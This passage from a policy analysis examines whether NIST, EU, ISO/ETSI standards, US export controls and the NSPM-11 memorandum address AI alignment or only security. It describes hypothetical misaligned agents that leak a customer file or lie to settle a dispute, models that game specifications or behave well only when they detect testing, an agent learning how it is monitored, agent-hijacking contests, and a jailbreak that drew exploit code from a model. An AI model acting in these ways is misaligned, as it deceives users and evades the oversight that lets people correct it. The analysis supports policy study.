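A related document does. A month earlier, CAISI had published NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which names three risks that come from the machine-learning models inside agents:

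- attackers may reach a model through the data it reads or the data it learns from
- somebody may have built a backdoor into the model on purpose
- a model that nobody has compromised may still threaten security

The request's examples of the last are models that "exhibit specification gaming or otherwise pursue misaligned objectives". Specification gaming means satisfying the letter of an instruction while defeating its purpose. NIST said in a shorter notice that such models may harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs".

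So the renamed center classified misalignment as a security risk, although its mandate never mentioned loss of control. This is the clearest reference to misalignment in NIST's current standards work, and it came from people writing about security. But the definition covers a misaligned model only if it threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability. The office agent that sent a contractor the whole customer file qualifies because it breached confidentiality. If the agent had instead settled the billing dispute by lying to the contractor, the case would probably fall outside the definition, because no data would have been leaked, changed or lost.

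The numbered questions after the background section also don't mention misalignment. The question about protections inside the model gives resistance to hidden instructions as its example. NIST did ask about some measures that would help anyway, including human approval for consequential actions and limits on what an agent can reach. These could have stopped the customer file from leaving the company. NIST also asked about ways to undo unwanted actions, but those would not have helped here because an email can't be recalled from a stranger's inbox.

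In its reply, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, tried to describe alignment in terms that security teams already use. Companies have long guarded against insiders, meaning employees who abuse legitimate access. The institute called a misaligned agent a "synthetic insider threat" and explained why it would be hard to catch. Its access is authorized, so defenses against intruders don't apply. It has no social life in which colleagues might notice something odd. It can also gather data, passwords and influence through individually permitted steps. The institute added that a capable agent could in principle work out how the organization watches it.

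Comparing AI agents to untrustworthy staff is useful because it gives a security department a reason to monitor agents that nobody has hacked, but it is less helpful for writing a test. Employers deal with untrustworthy staff largely through background checks, divided responsibilities and the threat of punishment, and only divided responsibilities carry over well to software.

Most of the other replies asked for something more modest. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* found that the most common position, taken by Amazon, Microsoft and CSET among others, was to extend existing frameworks rather than build a new one. NIST's own account of the replies, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), also reports wide agreement that established cybersecurity practice remains relevant but needs adapting. The commenters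 saw security concerns as a barrier to adoption and wanted the government to offer guidance, help share information and promote standards.

Extending an existing framework saves time and suits companies that have already paid to comply with it. It also carries over the framework's assumptions. Traditional access controls restrict what a program can access, but they do not ensure that the program uses its permissions for the purpose its owner intended.

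NIST's work on incidents has a wider scope. More than 400 people attended a workshop on the subject on May 14, 2026, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) says the resulting report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". The last phrase would include the agent in the billing dispute even if it had only lied. NIST plans to update its guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents, collect evidence, and clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. Better incident records could eventually show how often misalignment does damage, but they would not reveal misalignment in an agent before it goes into service.

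### The consortium and the evaluation platform

On May 29, 2026, NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium. The group had brought together more than 280 organizations to develop guidelines for measuring AI. NIST said that it would continue some earlier work but concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the use of American AI. It has six task groups:

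- draft standards for testing whether a system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use
- tools for assessing the risks and impacts of AI
- gaps and open questions in evaluation methods
- misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and susceptibility to attack
- templates for documenting data, models and tests
- chemical and biological security

None of these groups is dedicated to alignment. The groups on design requirements and on evaluation methods could take it up, since a system that pursues the wrong goal is unsuited to its intended use. The chemical and biological security group is the only one that NIST described as restarting from the old consortium.

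The group on misinformation and leaks works with IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, so that analysts can use language models with confidence. NIST is deleting references to misinformation from a framework for the general public while studying misinformation for intelligence agencies.

Outsiders can't tell how much safety work the NIST AI consortium did under its old name, so the renaming alone doesn't show that a safety program ended. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that NIST had never shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

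Serena Oduro of the research group Data & Society dates the narrowing to the institute's very start, before either renaming. She attended the November 2023 workshop where NIST began planning it. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, Oduro (2025) recalls that the proposed working groups included one on "Society and Technology". She asked for concerns such as discrimination to be part of every group's work, but instead the Society and Technology group became "Safety & Security". As she describes it, safety and security gained priority together, while fairness lost it. Oduro is a critic of the change, and this is one person's account.

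NIST is also working on measuring performance. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported in July that its AI Technology Evaluation will use exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas. Keeping the data exclusive should make it harder for developers to train on the answers. Such a score can be measured without assuming an attacker, and it doesn't show how a model uses its abilities when it takes a shortcut.

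### European and international standards

In Europe, by comparison, the main justification for the AI Act is protecting the public. In May 2023, the European Commission asked two European standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards to support the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Their joint committee, JTC 21, is writing them. The request covers ten subjects: risk management, data quality, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management, and procedures for checking conformity with the Act.

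Cybersecurity is one of the request's ten subjects, about the same share as in NIST's 2023 framework. Alignment is again missing. The request covers high-risk systems, not the general-purpose models for which the EU's Code of Practice makes companies consider misalignment.

The committee missed its original deadline of April 2025. In October 2025, it put a standard written for the Act out for public comment for the first time. That standard covered quality management. Until then, JTC 21 had mostly published European editions of international standards, including one on AI terms and another on risk management. The international risk standard was a poor fit for the Act because it deals with risks to an organization's own objectives, while the Act is about harm to people's health, safety and rights. The high-risk rules were postponed partly because the European standards were late.

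Companies had used quality-management standards for decades before anyone applied them to AI. The committee had this draft ready before those on accuracy or robustness more because it had a model to copy than because anyone feared foreign enemies.

ISO and IEC, which publish international standards, have also had the most success with management and procedure. Their best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of 2023, requires an organization to set policies, assess risks, keep records and improve, and auditors can certify that it does. It sets no minimum score for AI systems. The more technical ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks, including mathematical methods for proving that small changes to an input won't change the output beyond a set limit.

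ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 specification, comes closest to addressing alignment and loss of control. It covers the controllability of automated AI systems, including how an operator can observe a system's state and how control passes between machine and person. This is useful for a vehicle or an industrial robot when a person has to take over. But it treats the handover as an engineering problem and has no test for a system that acts to prevent it.

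ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, concentrates on security. In 2025 it published baseline requirements for securing AI models and systems, based on a British government code, and has since turned them into a full European standard. Its thirteen principles cover a system's life from design to disposal, and include protecting the supply chain, monitoring behavior and enabling people to take responsibility for the system. Monitoring might catch a misaligned agent, but the standard includes no method of testing for one beforehand.

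None of the American, European or international standards described here specifies a test for misalignment, even though the European ones address health and rights.

### Is alignment too immature to standardize?

The simplest explanation for the gap is that security is easier to standardize than alignment, regardless of framing. A testing standard needs a definition that different laboratories understand in the same way, a procedure they can repeat, and some agreement on what a good result is. Much of this exists for security. In its hijacking experiments, NIST counted how often an agent carried out a planted task, and it released its improvements to the testing software so that others could do the same. Alignment measures are mostly still at the research stage. Experts disagree about whose intentions a system should follow, and a model may behave well only because it detects that it is being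 tested.

Unlike a security framing, this explanation accounts for the absence of alignment from NIST's 2024 list of risks and from the 2023 European request. It also explains why NIST outlined controls for predictive programs before controls for agents, and why JTC 21 sent out a standard on quality management before one on robustness. A premature standard could also do harm. If a company could certify its office agent as "aligned" by having it answer a fixed set of questions, buyers might give the agent access to their customer files because it passed a test it had learned to recognize.

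But security is less settled than the argument implies. NIST called security evaluations "a continuously moving target". Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against every model. The number of successful attacks varied sharply between models, and more capable models were not always safer. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the less robust ones, but not the reverse. A test built from attacks on a less robust model would therefore overstate the security of a more robust one.

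In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, in support of continuous monitoring and updating as the model for AI security, which is very different from a test that a product passes once. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted wanted technical standards that provide "measurable security baselines" and a harmonized terminology, which suggests that the field still lacks them.

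NIST has been willing to work on security before the test methods are finished. For agent security, it has published a glossary, held a workshop and asked the public how mature a set of methods is. It also accepts "zero drafts", preliminary texts that give the formal standards process a starting point. None of these steps requires a finished test, so the same could be done for alignment now. A taxonomy could separate specification gaming from deception and from resistance to correction. A draft procedure could build on the existing tests that use tasks no model can solve honestly, and report how often a model cheats. Cheating is no harder to count than successful hijackings, though cheating on a programming task is only one part of misalignment.

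Maturity is an even worse explanation for what is happening to fairness. Statisticians have compared error rates between groups for decades, and European law requires checks for bias. NIST is revising its framework because the president directed it to in his Action Plan, not because those measures failed.

The immaturity of alignment methods convincingly explains why no standards body has produced a pass-or-fail test for alignment under any framing. It doesn't explain why NIST has a detailed vocabulary for attackers and no equivalent for misaligned agents, when its own request for information listed both among the security risks. Part of the reason is demand for agent security, since hijacking already keeps companies from buying agents. Another part is institutional habit, because NIST has large cybersecurity programs with catalogs and frameworks it can extend. Maturity also depends partly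 on earlier priorities, because methods improve when governments and companies fund work on them for long enough.

### Projects by property and status

| Project | Status | Main properties covered | Threat or problem it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Published in 2023, revision in progress | Reliability, security, privacy, fairness | Harm to people and organizations from any source |
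| NIST AI 800-1 | Second draft, January 2025 | Safeguards against misuse, weight security | Malicious users and thieves |
| NIST control overlays | Outline for predictive AI, January 2026 | Robustness against attackers, weight security, privacy | Breaches of confidentiality, integrity or availability |
| NIST cybersecurity profile for AI | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | Robustness against attackers | Hackers |
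| NIST taxonomy of attacks | Draft, comments due December 18, 2026 | Robustness against attackers, privacy | Attackers |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | Launched in February 2026 | Agent security and identity | Slow adoption |
| CAISI's request on agent security | Summary of replies published in 2026 | Robustness against attackers, provenance, some misalignment | Attackers, planted backdoors, misaligned models |
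| NIST work on incidents | Workshop report, November 2026 | Response to failures of any kind | Attacks, misuse, malfunction, unintended actions |
| NIST AI Technology Evaluation | Unveiled in July 2026 | Performance | No attacker |
| NIST AI Consortium | Renamed and recruiting, May 2026 | Reliability, documentation, chemical and biological security | Slow adoption, weapons |
| JTC 21 standards for the AI Act | First draft out for comment in October 2025, original deadline missed | Reliability, robustness, human control, data quality | Harm to health, safety and rights |
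| ISO/IEC 42001, 24029 and TS 8200 | Published | Management, robustness, human control | Poor management, unusual inputs, failed handovers |
| ETSI baseline for securing AI | Published in 2025, now a European standard | Robustness against attackers, provenance | Attackers and compromised suppliers |

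## Which properties do export controls protect?

NIST's guidance is voluntary, but a company that breaks an export control can face criminal penalties. Governments developed these controls to keep weapons and sensitive technology away from hostile states, long before anyone applied them to AI. If a security framing pushes alignment aside anywhere, it should do so in export controls. The design of the controls may also contribute to alignment being pushed aside, because officials made them to track goods and buyers, not to study how a product behaves.

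### How an export control works

Under American export controls, the government lists items, such as chips above a certain speed, and names the countries or companies that cause concern. To send a listed item to them, an exporter must apply for a license, which officials may grant, refuse or grant with conditions. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs this system for technology with both civilian and military uses, and the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications.

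Export controls can apply to technology that never leaves the country. Under the doctrine of "deemed exports", an engineer in California who shares controlled technology with a foreign colleague in the same office has exported it to the colleague's country.

Officials decide export-control cases on facts they can check from outside, including how powerful the hardware is, where it is, who holds a model's weights and which country the users come from. Computing power is especially hard to hide. For example, training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take 100 days on about 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed.

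The chips and amount of computing used to train a model reveal very little about its goals. Suppose two companies use the same chips and the same amount of computing to train two office agents, and only one of the agents would send a customer file to a contractor to settle a billing dispute. An export official would treat the two models alike. A license could in principle require a test for misalignment, but the AI controls of 2025 and 2026 did not require one.

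### The AI Diffusion rule

BIS published its most ambitious AI control, the AI Diffusion rule, on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) explains that the rule covered chips, model weights and the security of places that store advanced chips. It created a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips, with exceptions for favored countries and approved data centers, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025).

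The rule would also have been the first American export control on model weights. It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 order. Companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries could mostly rely on an exception, while BIS would by default refuse applications for other recipients. The rule left out open models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. That was realistic, because a license requirement is useless once anyone can download the weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work after publication, but "only at the right chokepoints".

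Foreign data centers that wanted large numbers of chips could apply for approved status. To get it, they had to meet conditions on cybersecurity, physical security, staff vetting and customers, and limit their dependence on suppliers from rival countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary stated the aim as "secure ecosystems for the responsible diffusion and use of AI", but none of the conditions concerned how models behave. The rule therefore required weight security and some control of provenance, but did not address alignment.

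Companies never had to comply with the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) had given them 120 days to prepare, and a year for three of the security paragraphs. On May 13, 2025, two days before the first deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The administration said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged diplomatic relations (Steptoe, *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, 2025), and it promised a replacement.

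Neither reason was an objection to guarding model weights in particular. The weight control and the data-center conditions disappeared because they were in the same rule as unpopular limits on chip sales. Concerns about competitiveness therefore led to the removal of a security property, much as they delayed Europe's high-risk rules.

### Denying chips to rivals and selling them to everyone else

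American export policy aims both to deny American technology to rivals and to sell it so widely that foreign customers come to depend on it, and these aims often conflict. The Biden administration pursued the first aim in October 2022, when it restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) reports that some commentators compared those controls to the Cold War containment of the Soviet Union.

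On the day the Diffusion rule was rescinded, BIS also issued guidance that using or selling certain Huawei Ascend AI chips would break American export law, even for people outside the United States, according to Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025). The guidance put pressure on a Chinese military supplier, but it also discouraged foreign customers from buying chips that compete with American ones.

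Two months later, Trump created a program to export complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) urge the administration to use the program as "economic statecraft" instead of approving deals that industry would pursue anyway.

The current rule on chips for China is a compromise between the two motives. BIS considers license applications for chips below two limits, as the blog Smart AI Trends (2026) describes. One is on memory bandwidth, at 6,500 gigabytes per second. The other is on "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes:

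total processing performance = speed × bit length

The limit is 21,000. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, and multiplying that figure by eight gives a score of 15,832. AMD's MI325X scores about 20,900, so close to the limit that officials may well have chosen the number to fit a chip already on sale. Newer chips exceed the limit. According to the blog, about ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba and Tencent, may buy up to 75,000 H200s each, and another cap ties sales in China to sales in the United States.

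Enforcement against particular buyers has also slowed. S&P Global (2026) reported that, as of July 2026, BIS had not added a company to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. At the time, the agency was asking Congress to more than double its enforcement budget.

Someone who wants to keep a technology from a rival needs to know who will receive it, but has little reason to ask whether it works as intended. Sellers have more reason to ask because customers avoid products they can't trust, so the desire to sell could support alignment as a matter of product quality. It hasn't done so in policy so far. Trump's order on export packages calls for measures to ensure "the security and cybersecurity" of AI systems but does not mention whether the systems pursue their users' goals.

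### Why Commerce restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to finished models. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and is meant for selected organizations that defend computer systems.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
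| June 12 | Commerce requires a license for access by any foreign national, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| June 18 | Four members of Congress ask Commerce for its legal basis and evidence |
| June 26 | Commerce allows a group of American organizations to use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Commerce acted through an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a license. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department has often sent such letters about chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, usually to stop sales to specific customers. This letter instead applied to every foreign national in the world.

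The letter relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the export regulations, applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military-intelligence service.

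Mayer Brown identifies two weaknesses in this legal argument. The law covers technology needed to develop, produce or use another item, which the letter didn't name. Customers also use these models over the internet without receiving the weights, and BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. A bill in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought BIS lacked it. A customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

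The government said it feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But foreign access alone can't have been the problem, because the department later allowed Fable to be used worldwide again, and Anthropic announced no nationality check.

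Hacking ability doesn't fully explain the decision either. The models' skill made any flaw in their protections more alarming, and an official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own systems. Yet officials had tested Fable before its release, and Reuters quoted a person close to the company as saying they had approved it. Anthropic reported no reduction in the model's abilities before it returned.

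Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The official told Axios that the administration asked Anthropic to pause the release and sent the letter when the company did not. On this evidence, the jailbreak prompted the action, the model's hacking ability made it seem urgent, and foreign access was the legal basis for it.

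That reading is an inference, because the letter gave no details of the concern. At a July House hearing covered by S&P Global, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler declined to say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand. He said the decision reflected "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not a phone call. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), some observers suspected retaliation for Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon, but the administration's allies denied it.

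The jailbreak may have been minor. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company later tested eight other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. If so, a foreign spy could have gotten the same capability from a freely downloadable model, despite the directive. Anthropic had an interest in that result, and matching one demonstration doesn't show how far a skilled attacker could have taken the technique. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company, and the four members of Congress also asked whether other available models had the same capability in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*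 (2026).

### What changed before the models returned

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the main technical change, a new classifier the company trained. This smaller AI system screens for dangerous requests. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless programming requests than before. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If the researchers thought the old safeguards were that strong, the emergency is harder to understand.

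Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official tests. It began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. It would not cover a model that broke into a computer unprompted, because that would not involve a jailbreak.

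Commerce Secretary Lutnick nevertheless wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The word had a political meaning here, as it did in CAISI's scores for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. The changes Anthropic described dealt with safeguards and government access, and none tested whether the model deceives its users or takes harmful shortcuts.

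### Is this a licensing system?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the government now licenses frontier models in practice. No single step creates a license, he writes, but together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. In a later article for the legal publication Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), Conner asks which models the unpublished federal framework covers and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments.

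Conner's best evidence is that OpenAI then limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners on June 26, at the government's request. Its chief executive called this "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch about two weeks later. OpenAI had agreed to the limits, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with public disclosure and court review.

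The government says its review of new models under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary. Kessler told the House that the letter to Anthropic needed no review by other departments. S&P Global reported that he also said the agency had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of companies that stay outside the order's process, and that companies now knew this. That remark supports Conner's position more than the government's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a June 26 letter in which Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time".

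For any company that fears being next, the arrangement works like a license, but without the published criteria a license normally has. Companies can only infer from past cases what officials want, and the known cases concern hacking, jailbreaks and approved users. A company preparing a release therefore has a strong reason to put its effort into safeguards but no comparable reason to do more alignment work, even though the government could use the same power to demand it.

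Abrupt restrictions also work against the aim of selling American AI. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that they could shift foreign sales to Chinese developers. RUSI cites a British coalition planning a "fully sovereign" frontier model and Singapore's national program, which is building on Alibaba's Qwen.

### Measures against distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. A company might ask a leading model a million programming questions and train its own model on the answers. Controls on weights cannot prevent this, because the weights never leave the developer's servers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which could easily pass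 for ordinary use.

According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, Executive Order 14409 makes it American policy to protect intellectual property from "adversary exploitation". The phrase is broad enough to include distillation, but none of the tasks in the summary deals with it. The legal theory behind the June 12 letter could do more to prevent distillation. If remote access counts as an export, the government could require a license before a Chinese company queries an American model even once. Someone with a false identity would still gain access, so developers have to do most of the prevention. They can verify customers, look for coordinated accounts and limit heavy use.

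These measures mainly protect a commercial and national lead. They also have some safety value, because a copy may acquire dangerous abilities without the original's refusals. One measure is to hide the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. This makes distillation harder, but it conflicts with alignment research because outside researchers use that reasoning to look for deception. When OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of its o1 model in 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Developers could avoid much of this conflict by showing the reasoning to vetted researchers and hiding it from the public.

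### Do export controls help alignment indirectly?

Export controls don't measure alignment, but they might help it by giving American companies more time to work on it. If chip controls kept Chinese developers a year behind instead of six months, American companies could spend six more months studying a model's goals before release and still be ahead.

In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind leading US models, but the estimate doesn't show how much of that lead is due to export controls. Licensing H200 sales to Chinese firms also shortens the lead. The bigger problem is that the controls don't require anyone to use the extra time for alignment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also compete with one another, and slowing Chinese companies doesn't ease that competition.

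The action against Fable 5 caused a delay of more than two weeks, and the work Anthropic reported from that time dealt with a jailbreak. A company under pressure from officials fixes what the officials complained about. The directive may even have delayed alignment work, because it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models. As written, it also covered Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before release.

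Preventing theft is a better argument. Someone who steals a model's weights can remove its refusals, and the developer can no longer monitor, correct or shut down the copy. If the model also has harmful goals that nobody has noticed, the people most able to fix it can't fix the stolen copy. Keeping a dangerous model under human control therefore requires weight security.

Export licensing doesn't stop thieves, because they don't apply for licenses. Guarded buildings, vetted staff and secure networks do stop them, and the Diffusion rule would have made these a condition of getting chips in bulk. Under the memorandum NSPM-11, defense, energy and intelligence officials must work with industry to secure data centers, which could include joint testing and technical support. This may help willing companies, but it isn't a condition they have to meet.

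Even perfect weight security would only prevent copies of a model from being stolen. The office agent that sent the customer file to a contractor could have been running on its developer's own servers, for an American customer, in compliance with every export rule.

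## What do armed forces require of the AI they buy?

Military buyers have more reason than export officials to care about an AI system's goals. An export official mainly needs to know who will receive a model, but a commander who depends on one also needs to know what it will do. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum for the military, the intelligence agencies and other national-security offices. It replaced Biden's NSM-25 and tells these agencies to adopt only AI that people can steer and control, which comes closer to requiring alignment than anything in Trump's earlier AI orders. It binds agencies, not companies, but the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's terms to appear in government contracts (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

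### Four required properties

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires every AI system these agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" by design, and it defines all four words. Suppose a military supply office used the same kind of agent that leaked the customer file, but with access to delivery records.

| Property | Definition in NSPM-11 | How the supply agent could fall short |
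|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system can "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions" | It confuses two addresses and emails the wrong contractor |
| Robustness | It can keep up its performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions" | It makes mistakes when wartime orders look nothing like peacetime ones |
| Steerability | People can shape its "internal behavior" so that it pursues "a given set of objectives" | It sends a contractor the whole delivery schedule to settle a bill, and retraining doesn't cure the habit |
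| Controllability | People can monitor its operation and results, and correct it when necessary | Nobody can see what it is sending or stop it |

None of these definitions mentions an attacker. Under "robustness", a hostile email and a snowstorm would both count as unusual circumstances. Protection against attackers comes mainly under a separate term, "AI security", which means safeguarding the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems. The four main requirements are broad enough to cover failures that no enemy causes, even though the memorandum deals with war and espionage. This suggests that a security framing does not always narrow attention to hostile outsiders.

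Steerability is close to alignment but differs from it in two ways. First, alignment describes how a system behaves, while steerability is people's ability to shape its goals. A developer with excellent methods for shaping a model's goals might use them badly, leaving a steerable model that pursues the wrong objectives. Second, a model can be steerable regardless of who is steering it. If it adopts any objective it receives, a hijacker can direct it as easily as its owner can, so a military buyer needs security along with steerability.

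The words "internal behavior" mean that the definition requires more than acceptable test outputs. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would produce acceptable answers, even though its developer had failed to shape its internal behavior. Taken literally, the definition gives agencies a reason to want interpretability research as well as more test questions.

### The chain of command as the source of goals

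NSPM-11 largely settles whose intentions a system should follow by pointing to the chain of command, which it defines as the line of properly designated people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons so that the military adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command". A system is thus meant to pursue the goals of the officers and civilian leaders in charge, within the law and government policy, regardless of the developer's own views about proper use.

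It is unclear how an AI system should handle orders that are not "lawful". Soldiers must refuse clearly illegal orders, so an officer who wants to commit a crime needs other people to cooperate. An AI system that pursues any objective it receives would remove that check, while one that refuses illegal orders would need some way to recognize them. NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads responsible for ensuring that the use of AI respects privacy law and civil liberties, and that nobody uses it for unlawful surveillance. The memorandum doesn't specify whether a system should ever refuse its commander.

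*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, contains separate assessments by Nguyen and Michael Horowitz. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging technology, approves of this part of the memo and writes that experts from both parties have argued for years that humans must remain responsible for military AI. But holding people responsible after the fact is a weaker protection than refusal, especially if a system acts faster than anyone can review.

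### Research and testing

In the memorandum, Trump directed agencies to prioritize research on technologies that enable all four properties. This is firmer than the AI Action Plan's recommendation a year earlier, but the memorandum itself provides no funding.

The military had already done related work through DARPA, whose Explainable AI program, begun in 2017, tried to build systems that could give users understandable reasons for their decisions. A later DARPA program, In the Moment, dealt with decisions on which experts disagree, such as which casualty to treat first. Its researchers tried to measure how closely an algorithm's choices match those of a medic whom others trust. This tests alignment with a particular person and produces a number that officials could use in a contract. But the test covers only scenarios the testers wrote, so it is much weaker evidence of how a general-purpose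 agent would act in situations nobody foresaw.

The memorandum's testing provisions are narrower than its list of required properties. It orders testing to assure the "confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability, and interoperability" of AI systems. Reliability is the only one of the four required properties on that list. By October 3, 2026, defense and intelligence officials were to submit two documents to the White House:

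- a joint strategy for managing AI risks, with baseline security practices
- standard methods for testing and verifying AI used in national security, with the military's share of the work going through the director of the NSA

The strategy's stated purpose is again to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. The general requirement gives officials grounds to include tests of steerability in the standard methods, but they have no specific instruction to do so, and the NSA's experience is mostly in protecting and breaking into computers. Agencies must also plan a test range for military and intelligence AI, if Congress pays for it.

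NSPM-11 makes something close to alignment a requirement and a research priority, but its instructions for testing name mostly the traditional aims of computer security. This is a subtler version of the pattern in NIST's work on agents, where misalignment appeared among the risks but not in the numbered questions. Immature methods could explain the gap in NSPM-11 just as well as the security framing, since it makes sense to order research on a property that nobody yet knows how to test.

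Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer and the other assessor for the Council on Foreign Relations, reads the standard more generously. He takes it to mean that a system must be secure, that officials test it before deployment and monitor it in use, and that they can cut it off "the moment it goes wrong". He adds that a standard's value depends on the means of verifying it.

### The bar on disabling systems

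Agencies must also ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no "commercial entity or adversary" can stop, degrade or materially change an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval if American forces depend on it. This requirement is meant to assure the state's access, and it treats suppliers and enemies as sources of the same danger. For example, a unit that relies on a model to interpret radar data must not lose it during an operation, whether because of a hacker or a company's lawyer.

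The bar changes who can respond to misalignment. If a developer discovers that one of its models deceives users in rare circumstances, it can withdraw the model from ordinary customers the same day, but the military's copy would keep running until officials agreed to replace it. They might agree quickly, and keeping the decision with the government fits the memorandum's idea of controllability. But the people who know the model best could not act alone, so the government would need its own experts to judge their warning.

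Trump also told agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The rule covers subcontractors too, but agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year for urgent needs, testing and some other purposes, and must report each one to the White House. If read broadly, the rule could apply to a company that keeps supplying systems nobody can control. Both assessments for the Council on Foreign Relations connect these contract provisions to a different kind of conduct, Anthropic's refusal to drop limits on how the Pentagon used its models.

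### What Anthropic refused

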